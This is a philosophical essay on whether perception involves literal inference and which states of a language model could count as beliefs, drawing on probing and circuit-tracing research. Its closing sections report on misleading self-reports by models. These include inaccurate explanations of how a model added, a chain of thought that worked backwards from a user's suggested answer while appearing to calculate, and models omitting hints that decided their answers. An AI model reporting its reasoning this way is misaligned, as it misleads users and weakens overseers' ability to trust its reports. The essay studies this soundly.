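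The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who thinks the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, is less cautious. Ludwig and Munroe quote his claim that "The brain infers the causes of its sensory input using Bayes' rule", and note that he credits creatures' brains with prior beliefs about that input. Hohwy thinks some such inference obviously takes place, because any stimulation of the senses has many possible causes and people still perceive the right one. Ludwig and Munroe object that he assumes people could do this only by inference. A visual system simply built to respond to ambiguous shading as if the light came from above would also usually get the right answer.

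### Kiefer's network

Kiefer (2017) offers another defence in *Literal Perceptual Inference*. He accepts Harman's view that to infer is to make one's beliefs fit together better while changing them as little as possible, and he argues that certain neural networks do this.

In a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983, each unit stands for a proposition and is either on, for true, or off, for false. Each unit has a fixed bias, and its connections to other units have weights. Its chance of being on is

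1 / (1 + e^−(bias + weights from the units that are on))

The commuter's inference from the wet street is an example. It rained on 30% of nights, and a wet street was 19 times as likely after rain as after a dry night (95% against 5%). The "rain" unit therefore has a bias of ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and its connection from the "wet" unit has a weight of ln(19), or about 2.94. When "wet" is on, these add up to about 2.10, and "rain" comes on with a probability of 0.89, the same as the probability calculated with Bayes's rule. (The network needs a further adjustment to treat a dry street as evidence against rain.) With many connected units, the network tends to settle into states in which the propositions fit the input and one another, which Kiefer identifies with coherence in Harman's sense.

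Kiefer ties inference to a tendency to preserve truth, but he can also allow for bad inferences. For example, someone who ignores how often it rains reasons as if the chance of rain were 50%, and so becomes 95% confident that it rained. Kiefer suggests that she has reasoned correctly about a misdescribed problem.

Kiefer thinks that the perceiver herself, rather than a part of her, makes the inference unconsciously, much as someone can wake from a nap with the solution to a problem. He thinks this because he denies that perception happens in a closed module. He cites evidence that brain areas involved in higher cognition affect how people recognise objects, and argues that perception draws on a person's whole model of the world. If the process took place entirely within a module, he says, it could still fit Harman's description, but it wouldn't be the inference of the subject who reasons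 consciously.

Rescorla and Kiefer both hold that perception literally involves inference, but they disagree about who makes the inference. The Müller-Lyer illusion is awkward for Kiefer because the viewer's belief that the lines are equal in length should be part of the most coherent view, yet it doesn't change how the lines look.

Kiefer also admits that one can interpret any system of interdependent variables as a set of propositions, which might seem to make inference too common to be interesting. He answers that his account of inference is only as trivial as the account of representation combined with it. A defence of literal inference must therefore show that the internal states really represent something.

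### Whether a module can be a reasoner

Ludwig and Munroe argue that if a module's processes are real inferences, the module must contain an agent that makes them, which they call a *homunculus*, or little man. They give three reasons. A version of Boghossian's taking condition requires someone to take the premises to support the conclusion. An inference also involves attitudes such as beliefs, which someone must have. Finally, the inferences would involve concepts that the perceiver may lack, since small children and animals can see how large things are without knowing any geometry. So the agent must be something smaller than the perceiver.

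Someone who rejects the taking condition, as Wright does, can ignore the first reason. The second is harder to avoid if every inference has to start from attitudes.

They then argue that no module qualifies as an agent. Like Mellor, they tie belief to desire. A tree's rings vary with rainfall, but they aren't beliefs about rainfall, because the tree doesn't use them to get anything. A visual module has a function, but so do the heart and the small intestine, and nobody thinks those organs have goals.

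Some Bayesian models appear to include goals. Suppose a shape on the path is 90% likely to be a stick and 10% likely to be a snake. A person sees one or the other, not a mixture, so the model needs a rule for choosing. The usual rule takes into account how bad each mistake would be, and since missing a snake is much worse than jumping at a stick, she might see a snake. Ludwig and Munroe ask for whom the mistake would be bad, since the snake would bite the person, not her visual system. They add that choosing in this way isn't really inferring what is there, just as someone who accepts Pascal's argument that it is in their interest to believe in God hasn't inferred that God exists.

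A defender might say that the module works towards the person's goals without having any of its own, as an accountant can work towards a firm's goals without caring about them. But the accountant does have goals of her own, such as being paid, and we can make sense of her as believing and inferring things partly because she has them. The comparison therefore supports Ludwig and Munroe.

They make a similar argument about concepts. To use Emmert's law, a module would need the concepts of angle, distance and multiplication. Having a concept means being able to apply it to more than one subject, and nobody thinks a visual module could use multiplication to work out a bill. They compare the supposed module to a vision scientist with tunnel vision, who can make only one kind of inference and can't think about anything else.

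This argument works against theorists who think perceptual inferences are of the same kind as ordinary ones. Fodor, for instance, wrote in 1984 that perception is the same kind of process as Sherlock Holmes identifying a criminal from a cigar band. The argument is less effective against those who think perceptual states represent things without concepts, as a map does. If Buckner is right that animals can infer from how closely one situation resembles others, inference may not require such general concepts. But the animals in his account still want things, so the argument from goals seems stronger.

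### Smaller and simpler agents

Ludwig and Munroe argue that even if a module could be an agent, this wouldn't explain how thinking is possible, because it would explain one thinker by citing another. If the module needs still smaller thinkers inside it, as Fodor's little man seemed to, the explanation never ends.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett gave a reply much like Fodor's, that the agents can become less intelligent at each level until a machine could do their tasks.

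A mechanism that Ernst and Banks suggest for combining sight and touch shows what the lowest level might look like. Suppose that each of a row of neurons responds most strongly to one height and less strongly to others. One row receives input from the eyes and another from the hand. The responses to the block could be as follows, as percentages of the strongest possible response:

| Preferred height | Response to sight | Response to touch | Product |
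|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 100% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 51 mm | 61% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| 52 mm | 14% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 53 mm | 1.1% | 32% | 0.4% |

If other neurons multiply the two responses, the largest product is at 51 mm. With neurons for every tenth of a millimetre, the largest product would be at 51.2 mm, exactly the value the rule gives. Yet no part of this mechanism calculates a variance or a weight. If the block becomes harder to see, the responses to sight spread out over more neurons, and the largest product moves towards 56 mm.

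Ludwig and Munroe make two objections to Dennett's reply. The first is that even an unintelligent agent needs beliefs, preferences and concepts to make inferences. The second is that lower-level tasks don't necessarily involve simpler concepts, since the concept of retinal disparity is no simpler than that of size. These objections count against a hierarchy that has reasoners at every level, but not against the row of neurons, which contains no reasoners.

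But then Ludwig and Munroe can ask why anyone should posit a reasoner at the higher levels. If what the module does can eventually be explained without inference, it could have been explained that way from the start. So either the explanation never ends or it never needed to attribute inferences to the module.

This might seem to prove too much, since there is presumably also a neural explanation of why the commuter came to believe that it had rained, and that doesn't make her inference unnecessary. Ludwig and Munroe could answer that there is independent evidence that people make inferences, whereas the only evidence that a module does is that its inferences would help to explain something.

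That is often good enough in science, as Rescorla's comparison with subatomic particles suggests. The rule about variances also explains why differently arranged brains would do well to arrive at 51.2 mm, whereas the table shows only how one arrangement of neurons could get there. That gives us a reason to keep the rule, but the explanation doesn't improve if we add that a little agent is following it.

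The philosopher Frances Egan's account of computational explanation doesn't require an agent. As Ludwig and Munroe describe it, she separates the mathematical function that a mechanism computes from the "intentional gloss", which describes the mechanism's states as being about things in the world. The neurons in the example compute a weighted average, and a similar mechanism could average the readings of two thermometers. We describe the neurons' states as being about height because of the role they play when someone handles a block. According to Egan, such a description can also stand in for a computational theory until the theory is finished.

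If Egan is right, the regress never begins, because computing a function doesn't require anyone to understand it. That would give Dennett's side a way to explain perception, but it wouldn't show that the visual system makes inferences.

### Bennett and Hacker's charge

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a more sweeping objection. They thought that saying the brain infers something makes no sense, rather than being false. We credit people with inferences because of what they say and do. A detective names the culprit and gives her reasons, and the commuter decides not to water the garden. A brain does nothing of this kind. In their view, scientists who say that it infers commit the mereological fallacy.

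But some words apply both to a whole and to its parts. If someone's hand touches the block, she touches it too. Pointing out that the visual system is a part doesn't settle whether "infer" works the same way, which needs its own argument. Some parts clearly can make inferences. Ludwig and Munroe themselves begin with a research team that solves a problem none of its members could solve alone. Each member is a part of the team, and each reasons about a different piece of the problem.

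Bennett and Hacker could fairly reply that the members are human beings. But then the trouble with the visual system is that it lacks the beliefs, aims and activities that make it possible to describe the members as reasoning, not that it is a part. Ludwig and Munroe try to show this directly, so their argument seems like the better version of the objection.

Dennett's answer, that the likeness is close enough, is best understood as a defence of extending the word "inference", which scientists are free to do. In physics, a person who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no "work" on it, but she still gets tired. Similarly, a psychologist can call any process that combines information according to Bayes's rule an "inference", but this doesn't show that someone has drawn a conclusion, or that anyone is to blame if it is wrong.

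### Processes with the form of an inference

Ludwig and Munroe offer a way to keep much of what is useful in talk of unconscious inference. They call a process *ratiomorphic*, a word they take from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, if its causal structure matches that of a piece of reasoning and it produces perceptions that are generally useful to the person. The activity of the neurons in the example matches this argument: the block looks about 50 mm tall, give or take 1; it feels about 56 mm tall, give or take 2; so it is probably about 51 mm tall. The neurons' responses correspond to the steps, but no neuron accepts a premise.

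Anderson (2017), in *Of Bayes and Bullets*, allows for a similar view. He points out that one can use Bayes's rule to update beliefs or to adjust the settings of a control system, and he regards it as an open question which the brain is doing.

Ludwig and Munroe's view differs from instrumentalism because it requires a system's internal states to match the structure of the reasoning. Suppose an engineer built a machine that looked up the right height for each pair of readings in a long list. An instrumentalist could describe it with the same Bayesian model as the neurons, because it gives the same answers. But it would have no internal states that correspond to how reliable each sense is, so its structure wouldn't match the reasoning. Because Ludwig and Munroe's view requires this match, it can explain why people's estimates of distance shift towards the recent average, since something in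 them functions as a prior and changes with experience. Rescorla's argument counts against instrumentalists, but it doesn't show that the states are degrees of belief rather than just states with the same structure.

According to Ludwig and Munroe, it is useful to think of processes as ratiomorphic because it lets scientists describe a complicated mechanism in familiar terms, encourages them to ask how an engineer would design a system to do the same job, and can guide the search for the neurons involved. It also helps them predict illusions. If the visual system uses distance to determine size, misleading cues about distance should distort apparent size. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a drawing of a railway track that recedes into the distance, and the bar that seems further away looks longer.

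Ludwig and Munroe call this value heuristic, meaning that it helps people find and understand explanations but isn't part of them. This may understate its role, because if the brain has a structure that matches the reasoning, describing that structure is part of explaining why people see what they do. Ludwig and Munroe come close to saying this when they call the description a kind of sketch of the mechanism. The word "inference" seems to be the only part that is merely heuristic.

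Ludwig and Munroe also deny that the states inside a module represent anything. This conflicts with Kiefer's view that a network's states represent the world because the network as a whole has a similar structure to it, as a map does. They reply that the cars in one row of a car park may match those in the next, but neither row represents the other. A map represents a city because somebody uses it to get around, and nobody uses the structures in the visual system.

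One could answer that the whole person uses the visual system's representations without knowing it, as she uses her inner ear to keep her balance. Ludwig and Munroe would probably say that "use" then means only that the structures help to cause her perceptions. It's hard to say who is right. But a state can represent something without anyone inferring anything from it, as a map in a drawer does. So containing representations wouldn't be enough to make the visual system a reasoner.

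Zoe Jenkin argues that we can judge perceptual processes as rational or irrational even if they only have the form of inferences, a view that Siegel mentions in *Inference and Experience*. People's knowledge that bananas are yellow, for example, can affect the colour that a banana looks to them. Jenkin holds that such processes aren't inferences, but that we can still judge them as rational or irrational because experiences can have other rational relations to what produces them. *Direct Perception and the Predictive Mind* argues that even if perceptual mechanisms *are* inferential, this doesn't settle whether perceptual beliefs get their justification directly or indirectly.

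In the mug example, the process starts from disparity, which the viewer can't report. With the block, it starts from how tall the block looks and how tall it feels, which may both be perceptions of her own. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, found that people can't avoid merging different cues within one sense, but can avoid merging cues from different senses. So someone who holds the block may still be able to attend to how it looks separately from how it feels. If so, only the step that combines them would belong to a part of her.

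It would help to know whether she can influence that step. Participants in the original experiment never noticed that sight and touch disagreed, and Ernst and Banks wondered whether people who did notice would start to ignore one sense. If someone told her that the display was rigged and the block then seemed 56 mm tall, her belief would have changed the weights. If it still seemed 51 mm tall, she could conclude that it was really 56 mm tall, and that inference would be her own.

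## Which states of a language model could be its beliefs

Everyone in the dispute about the mug agrees that the viewer is the whole and her visual system is a part of her. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to act as an assistant. It isn't obvious what the whole is in this case, so we have to ask that first.

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token in a text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens' lists to each token's list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. These numbers are the model's *activations*. The model uses the last token's list in the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations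 in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". Software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The activations depend on the text, but the *weights*, which determine how each layer transforms its input, are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

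### The network, the conversation, the character and the system

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant that her train has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant suggests a hotel for Wednesday night, and the software around the model saves a note about the train. When she opens a new conversation the next morning, the software adds the note to it.

The trained network doesn't believe that the user's train leaves on Thursday, since her message didn't change its weights, which may also be serving thousands of other conversations. If anything has this belief, the first conversation is a better candidate, because its activations carried the information and affected the choice of hotel. But the model wasn't processing that conversation overnight, when the date was preserved in the saved text. If the belief lasted through the night, as a sleeping person's beliefs do, the believer is more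 plausibly the deployed system, including its notes and tools.

The remaining candidate is the assistant, understood as a character that the network produces in its text. The network can produce other characters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 and denies all knowledge of DNA. The network still has information about DNA in its weights, but that doesn't mean the character believes in DNA, just as Hamlet doesn't know how the play ends merely because the actor does.

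The same computation can be internal to one candidate believer and external to another. Suppose the assistant uses a search tool that ranks hotels by price. The ranking happens inside the deployed system, but only the result enters the conversation. If the system is what believes that a certain hotel is the cheapest, the ranking is part of how it formed that belief, and one can ask whether the ranking was the system's own inference. If the believer is the conversation, it relied on something like testimony, as a person does when reading a timetable that someone else drew up.

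The philosopher Grace Helton offers an argument that may help decide which of a model's states could be beliefs. She holds that someone has a belief only if she ought to change it in response to strong evidence against it, and that she ought to do so only if she can. A network with fixed weights apparently can't. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that models do learn from what they read within a conversation. That is a good defence of counting states formed during the conversation as beliefs, but evidence still can't change the information stored in the weights.

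Which states count as a language model's beliefs matters because an inference has to change a belief or intention. After training, no such changes occur in the network, though they might occur within a conversation. Training does change the network, but by adjusting its weights to make the desired output more probable, which doesn't look much like drawing a conclusion from other beliefs.

### Reading beliefs from behaviour

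*Interpretationists* hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. They don't require any particular internal state, so they can take seriously the remark that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models do enough to count as having beliefs. Producing text seems to count as action, since people do a great deal in text, and a person who could only type would still have beliefs. A more serious difficulty is that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as serving one set of goals. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning a chess game or writing a poem. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal of pleasing the user and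 doesn't always say what it believes.

Models that write software strengthen the case because they break a task into steps, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. But users set their goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such agents typically begin each session without memory of earlier ones and conclude that the evidence is not decisive.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well a single degree of belief can predict what a model does. They used 500 cases in each of three domains and asked for 16 outputs per case. In one domain, the outputs all depended on whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. The other domains were the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, sometimes specifying how bad each kind of mistake would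 be or what a bet would pay. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer one number, *z*, for the model's degree of belief, and used *z* to predict the other answers.

For decisions with a specified threshold *t*, they used this formula:

logit(chance of acting) = a + b × [logit(z) − logit(t)], where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If missing a case of the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, a rational agent should order a test when the probability of disease is above 1/3. Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 4. A model with a degree of belief of 0.5 would then order the test about 94% of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 0.2 about 6%. If *b* were only 1, these figures would be 67% and 33%, so the decision would depend much less on the belief.

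For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and generally explained 60–90% of the variation in them. Less capable models were much harder to predict. With the best models, the method also worked well on framings of the decision and whole domains that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit the formula.

This is good evidence that the best models' answers are less erratic than the worry about instability suggests. It is weaker evidence of belief, because all 16 questions about a case depend on the same fact. A calculator that computed one risk score per patient and compared it with different thresholds would be perfectly predictable in this way. An interpretationist could answer that the calculator does far too little else to count as a believer, but then the test needs to cover what else a model does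 with the supposed belief, such as combining it with beliefs about other subjects to reach new conclusions. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether interpretationism is true.

They also let a model reason for a while, split its reasoning into branches, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each branch. They found that beliefs change meaningfully as a model reasons, so it is sometimes useful to attribute them to one running instance rather than to the base model. This fits the suggestion that if anything infers, the conversation does.

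### Four standards for an internal belief

*Representationalists* hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right role in the system. Herrmann and Levinstein look for such states because they doubt that the usual behavioural methods are reliable for language models. Researchers can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks happens. A model can't receive the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could. The models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment responded sensibly to imaginary bets, but a model can follow instructions about a payoff without wanting it. However, researchers can inspect and alter a model's activations far more precisely than they can a person's brain.

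Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it mostly distinguishes truths from falsehoods on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
- *Coherence*: it fits together logically and doesn't depend on wording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
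- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Researchers usually look for such states with a *probe*, a small classifier whose only input is the model's activations. To train it, they run true and false sentences through the model and record a list of activations, *x*, for each. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *c* that make *w*·*x* + *c* positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones.

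A successful probe shows that the activations carry information that separates the true sentences it was tested on from the false ones, but not that they represent *truth*. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations, such as "Penguins can fly." When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. We would expect a result like this from a probe that detects whether the words in a sentence belong together, since it would do well on the original sentences and get the negated ones wrong, scoring about 50% on an equal mixture.

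Coherence alone isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because a state that registers whether a claim is both true and easy to verify could be coherent enough to pass the test. Real models also aren't perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact agreement with its formal theory of probability and recommends treating coherence as a matter of degree. It also distinguishes a belief's strength from its stability among other beliefs. For example, someone could be 95% confident of two things and give up only one of them when she learns something new.

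A probe can also succeed by finding information that the model does not use. Researchers trained one network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it a description of the board. Their probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe could have recovered the moves from the activations and computed the board from them. The researchers therefore altered the activations that seemed to represent a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also includes manipulation among its criteria for judging truth probes, along with correlation, generalization, locality and selectivity.

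The Othello network therefore uses its representation of the board, but only to predict moves. This makes the representation more like the state of Evans's rat than like a person's belief that a food is poisonous. The standard of use needs to include how many things a state is useful for.

Uniformity seems different in kind from the other standards. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth can correspond to different directions in a model's activations even for closely related sentences, such as positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, but they describe the standard as pragmatic, because scattered representations would be hard for researchers to find and interpret. Scattered representations could still be beliefs, even if researchers have reason to prefer uniform ones. A person's beliefs about cities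 and numbers would still be hers if her brain stored them in different ways.

### A log of a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to identify a model's propositional attitudes, not only its active concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is clear, it could be a goal, a belief or a supposition.

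Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that would list a model's most relevant attitudes over time. A log for a chess-playing system might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. He hopes to add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they help to form. Such a log could come close to recording a model's inferences, but only if the links showed whether one belief supports another or merely brings it to mind. Logs for the two commuters would contain the same entries, "it is wet outside" and "it rained", although only one of them inferred anything.

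Existing methods fall well short of identifying a model's beliefs. Sparse auto-encoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set, mostly find concepts. In one model, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But a concept of the bridge isn't a belief about it. Another feature was active when the model was sycophantic, but this doesn't show that the model was thinking about sycophancy, since people can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery.

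Kevin Meng and colleagues traced a model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to activations in its middle layers, then changed the network so that it answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than one sentence. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could normally use that belief in both directions. The altered state therefore seems to have been partly integrated, but less so than an ordinary belief.

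Chalmers doesn't think his programme depends on models having minds. He allows for *generalized* propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat could have: it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. This is a sensible way for researchers to avoid a philosophical dispute, but it can't settle whether a computation is an inference, because parts of the visual system would probably have such attitudes too.

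### Believing and going along

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that methods like these can't distinguish believing something from merely *accepting* it, that is, treating it as a basis for action. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. In court, her acceptance guides what she says, fits with her other claims and applies to many questions, as a belief would. But she may not act on it elsewhere, for example if the client asks to look after the lawyer's children. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by observing how models behave when their instructions, tools, training and conversation history vary.

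The objection is convincing against a probe that researchers train and test only on isolated sentences, but it doesn't favour behaviour over internal states, because researchers can also apply a probe in different contexts. If a model's output changed with the context while its internal marks of truth stayed the same, this would be some evidence that the model was saying something it didn't believe. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute, though they doubt that these methods contribute the most.

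Sturgeon and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this kind. They had Llama 3.3 70B take on the roles of 15 historical figures and types, and used probes to score false claims that each would have believed. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light waves travel through an ether. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a claim and then challenged it by asking whether it was sure.

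| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 question-and-answer examples in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that makes a model misbehave broadly | 0.28 | 56% |

After training on the in-character examples, the model claimed to be the character 98% of the time, but the activations behind its false claims hardly changed, so it seems to have been playing a role. The deeper character training is harder to interpret. It made the model defend its claims when challenged slightly more often than the training that caused broad misbehaviour did, but it shifted the probe's scores less than half as much. The challenges and the probe therefore point to different trainings as the one that changed the model's beliefs more. The comparison is rough because the misbehaving model was tested on different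 claims. That model also reasoned from its claims more consistently (82% of the time against 70%).

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. How to interpret the results also depends on whose beliefs are in question. If the believer is the character the model plays, then Darwin believes in the ether whatever the probe registers, just as Hamlet can believe in a ghost when the actor doesn't.

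### Doubts about the whole search

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that no state of a language model is a belief. Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but they got better at it partly by tracking the truth. Similarly, a model might represent some physics because this helps it predict the next word of a physics textbook. Their reply shows that Shanahan's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that a model predicts words, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs.

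Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two islands and learns to imitate them. When one islander describes a catapult she has invented, the octopus can't connect the word to anything. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a clever octopus might form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also note that many newer models process images as well as text. But they don't claim to know whether the octopus represents the catapult.

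There is also evidence that models do more than memorise. One network first memorised examples of a kind of addition, then switched to a general method that worked on new ones. But models that have learned a statement of the form "A is B" may fail on "B is A", much as the altered model failed on towers in Rome.

A more moderate doubt is that our concepts may not apply to language models in any definite way. Chalmers thinks "belief" covers several related notions and that disputes about which is *really* belief are partly verbal. This is plausible, but whether a model can use a piece of information in many kinds of reasoning is not a verbal question.

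### Premises and mere contributors

After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Researchers have found activations that represent grammatical number, and changing them from plural to singular should make "apple" more likely. These activations carry accurate information that the model uses. But they seem to be subdoxastic states, like a speaker's stored rule of grammar, because they help the model choose a word but don't lead to conclusions about anything else, such as how much fruit is left.

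The activations that carry the traveller's new departure date might affect more of the assistant's answers. Suppose she asks whether she can have dinner with a friend on Wednesday, how many nights she needs to pay for, and when her sister should water the plants. If the activations are a belief that the train leaves on Thursday, they should help to answer all of these questions, combined with different information each time. If she then writes that the train company has cancelled the Thursday service and moved her to Friday, the answers should change together. They shouldn't change if she only asks the assistant to write a story in which she leaves on Friday.

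All this could still come from many separate habits of prediction. To check, researchers would have to find the activations that seem to represent the departure day, change them to represent Friday instead of Thursday, and ask the same questions. If the assistant wrote "Friday" but still planned for a Thursday departure, the state would only have helped to produce a word. If its answers about the hotel, the dinner and the plants all changed to fit a Friday departure, the state would have served as a premise.

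## What language models can report about their own computations

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version of this test, which researchers at Anthropic ran on their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it added "Austin". The model might simply have learned that Dallas and Austin often occur together, or it might have first identified the state as Texas, which the sentence doesn't mention.

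To find out, they traced the computation in a simplified copy of the model, using the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. In the copy, a substitute made of 30 million features, few of which are active at once, replaces the small networks that transform each token's list of numbers. They labelled features by reading texts that activate them, so a feature that responds to texts about Texas is a "Texas" feature. For a given sentence, they worked out how strongly each active feature promoted or suppressed the others and the final word, then dropped the features that had little effect. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

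The diagram describes the copy, so the researchers checked it by altering activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

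So Claude used its representation of Texas much as a person would use a premise, at least for this question. But the diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the route through Texas wasn't the only cause of the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The simplified copy doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, and nobody can interpret the difference. The method also takes the attention mechanism's behaviour as given, so it can't explain why the model fetched information from one word and not another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a newer method that addresses this without a simplified copy.

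None of this shows that Claude has reportable access to the Texas step. If asked how it arrived at Austin, it would probably answer that Dallas is in Texas. That would be true, but anyone who knew some geography could say the same without observing anything inside Claude. A correct report is good evidence of access only if the model would have reported something else had it found the answer another way.

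### The carried one

For addition, the obvious report of the computation is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer. In this pathway, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits and relies on what is in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

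When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it gives 95. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying.

According to "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match how it actually adds because it learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which people wrote about their own methods. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to make correct answers more likely, and no text described the method that resulted.

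The tracing misses a lot elsewhere, so it could have missed a carrying step. But other models also seem to add in ways that schools don't teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add by manipulating these points. The angle round a helix can represent a number's last digit. If one full turn stands for ten, 36 is 0.6 of the way round and 59 is 0.9. Adding these gives 1.5 turns, which ends halfway round, where numbers ending in 5 lie.

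Attention lets a model draw on its activations from earlier in a conversation, so some record of the two pathways still existed when the model was asked about its calculation, but the model didn't use that record to describe them. The loss of the calculation therefore can't explain the model's mistake either. People make a similar mistake when they explain their choices by what would plausibly have caused them.

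### What a chain of thought leaves out

A *chain of thought*, the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, can help to produce that answer, unlike an explanation that comes afterward. Someone multiplying 23 by 47 might write down 20 × 47 = 940 and 3 × 47 = 141, then add these to get 1,081. When a model writes the same lines, it processes them as it produces the total, so they can be part of the calculation as well as a report of it.

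*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if the information in the question reaches the answer through it, and unfaithful if the information bypasses the written steps.

Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku taking a shortcut of this kind. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. (The cosine is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought reached the new answer instead. On a problem involving the square root of 64, which the model can calculate, it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

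Tracing is laborious, so most tests of faithfulness use only the text. The experimenter adds a hint to a question and, if the model follows it, checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges using it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two leading models with six kinds of hint and found that both usually did not mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The hints included a professor's opinion, a leaked answer and a claim about what the model had answered before.

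Over 498 multiple-choice questions, the models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. The rate also varied by type of hint. Models admitted to following their supposed earlier answers in only 35.5% of cases, and to following a professor in 53.9%.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the same experiment's results for keywords such as "professor" and "expert", and found that, by that standard, models that followed the professor mentioned the hint in their thinking about 97% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from chains of thought that mention the professor's view without saying that it determined the answer. Young warns that the two methods may measure different things.

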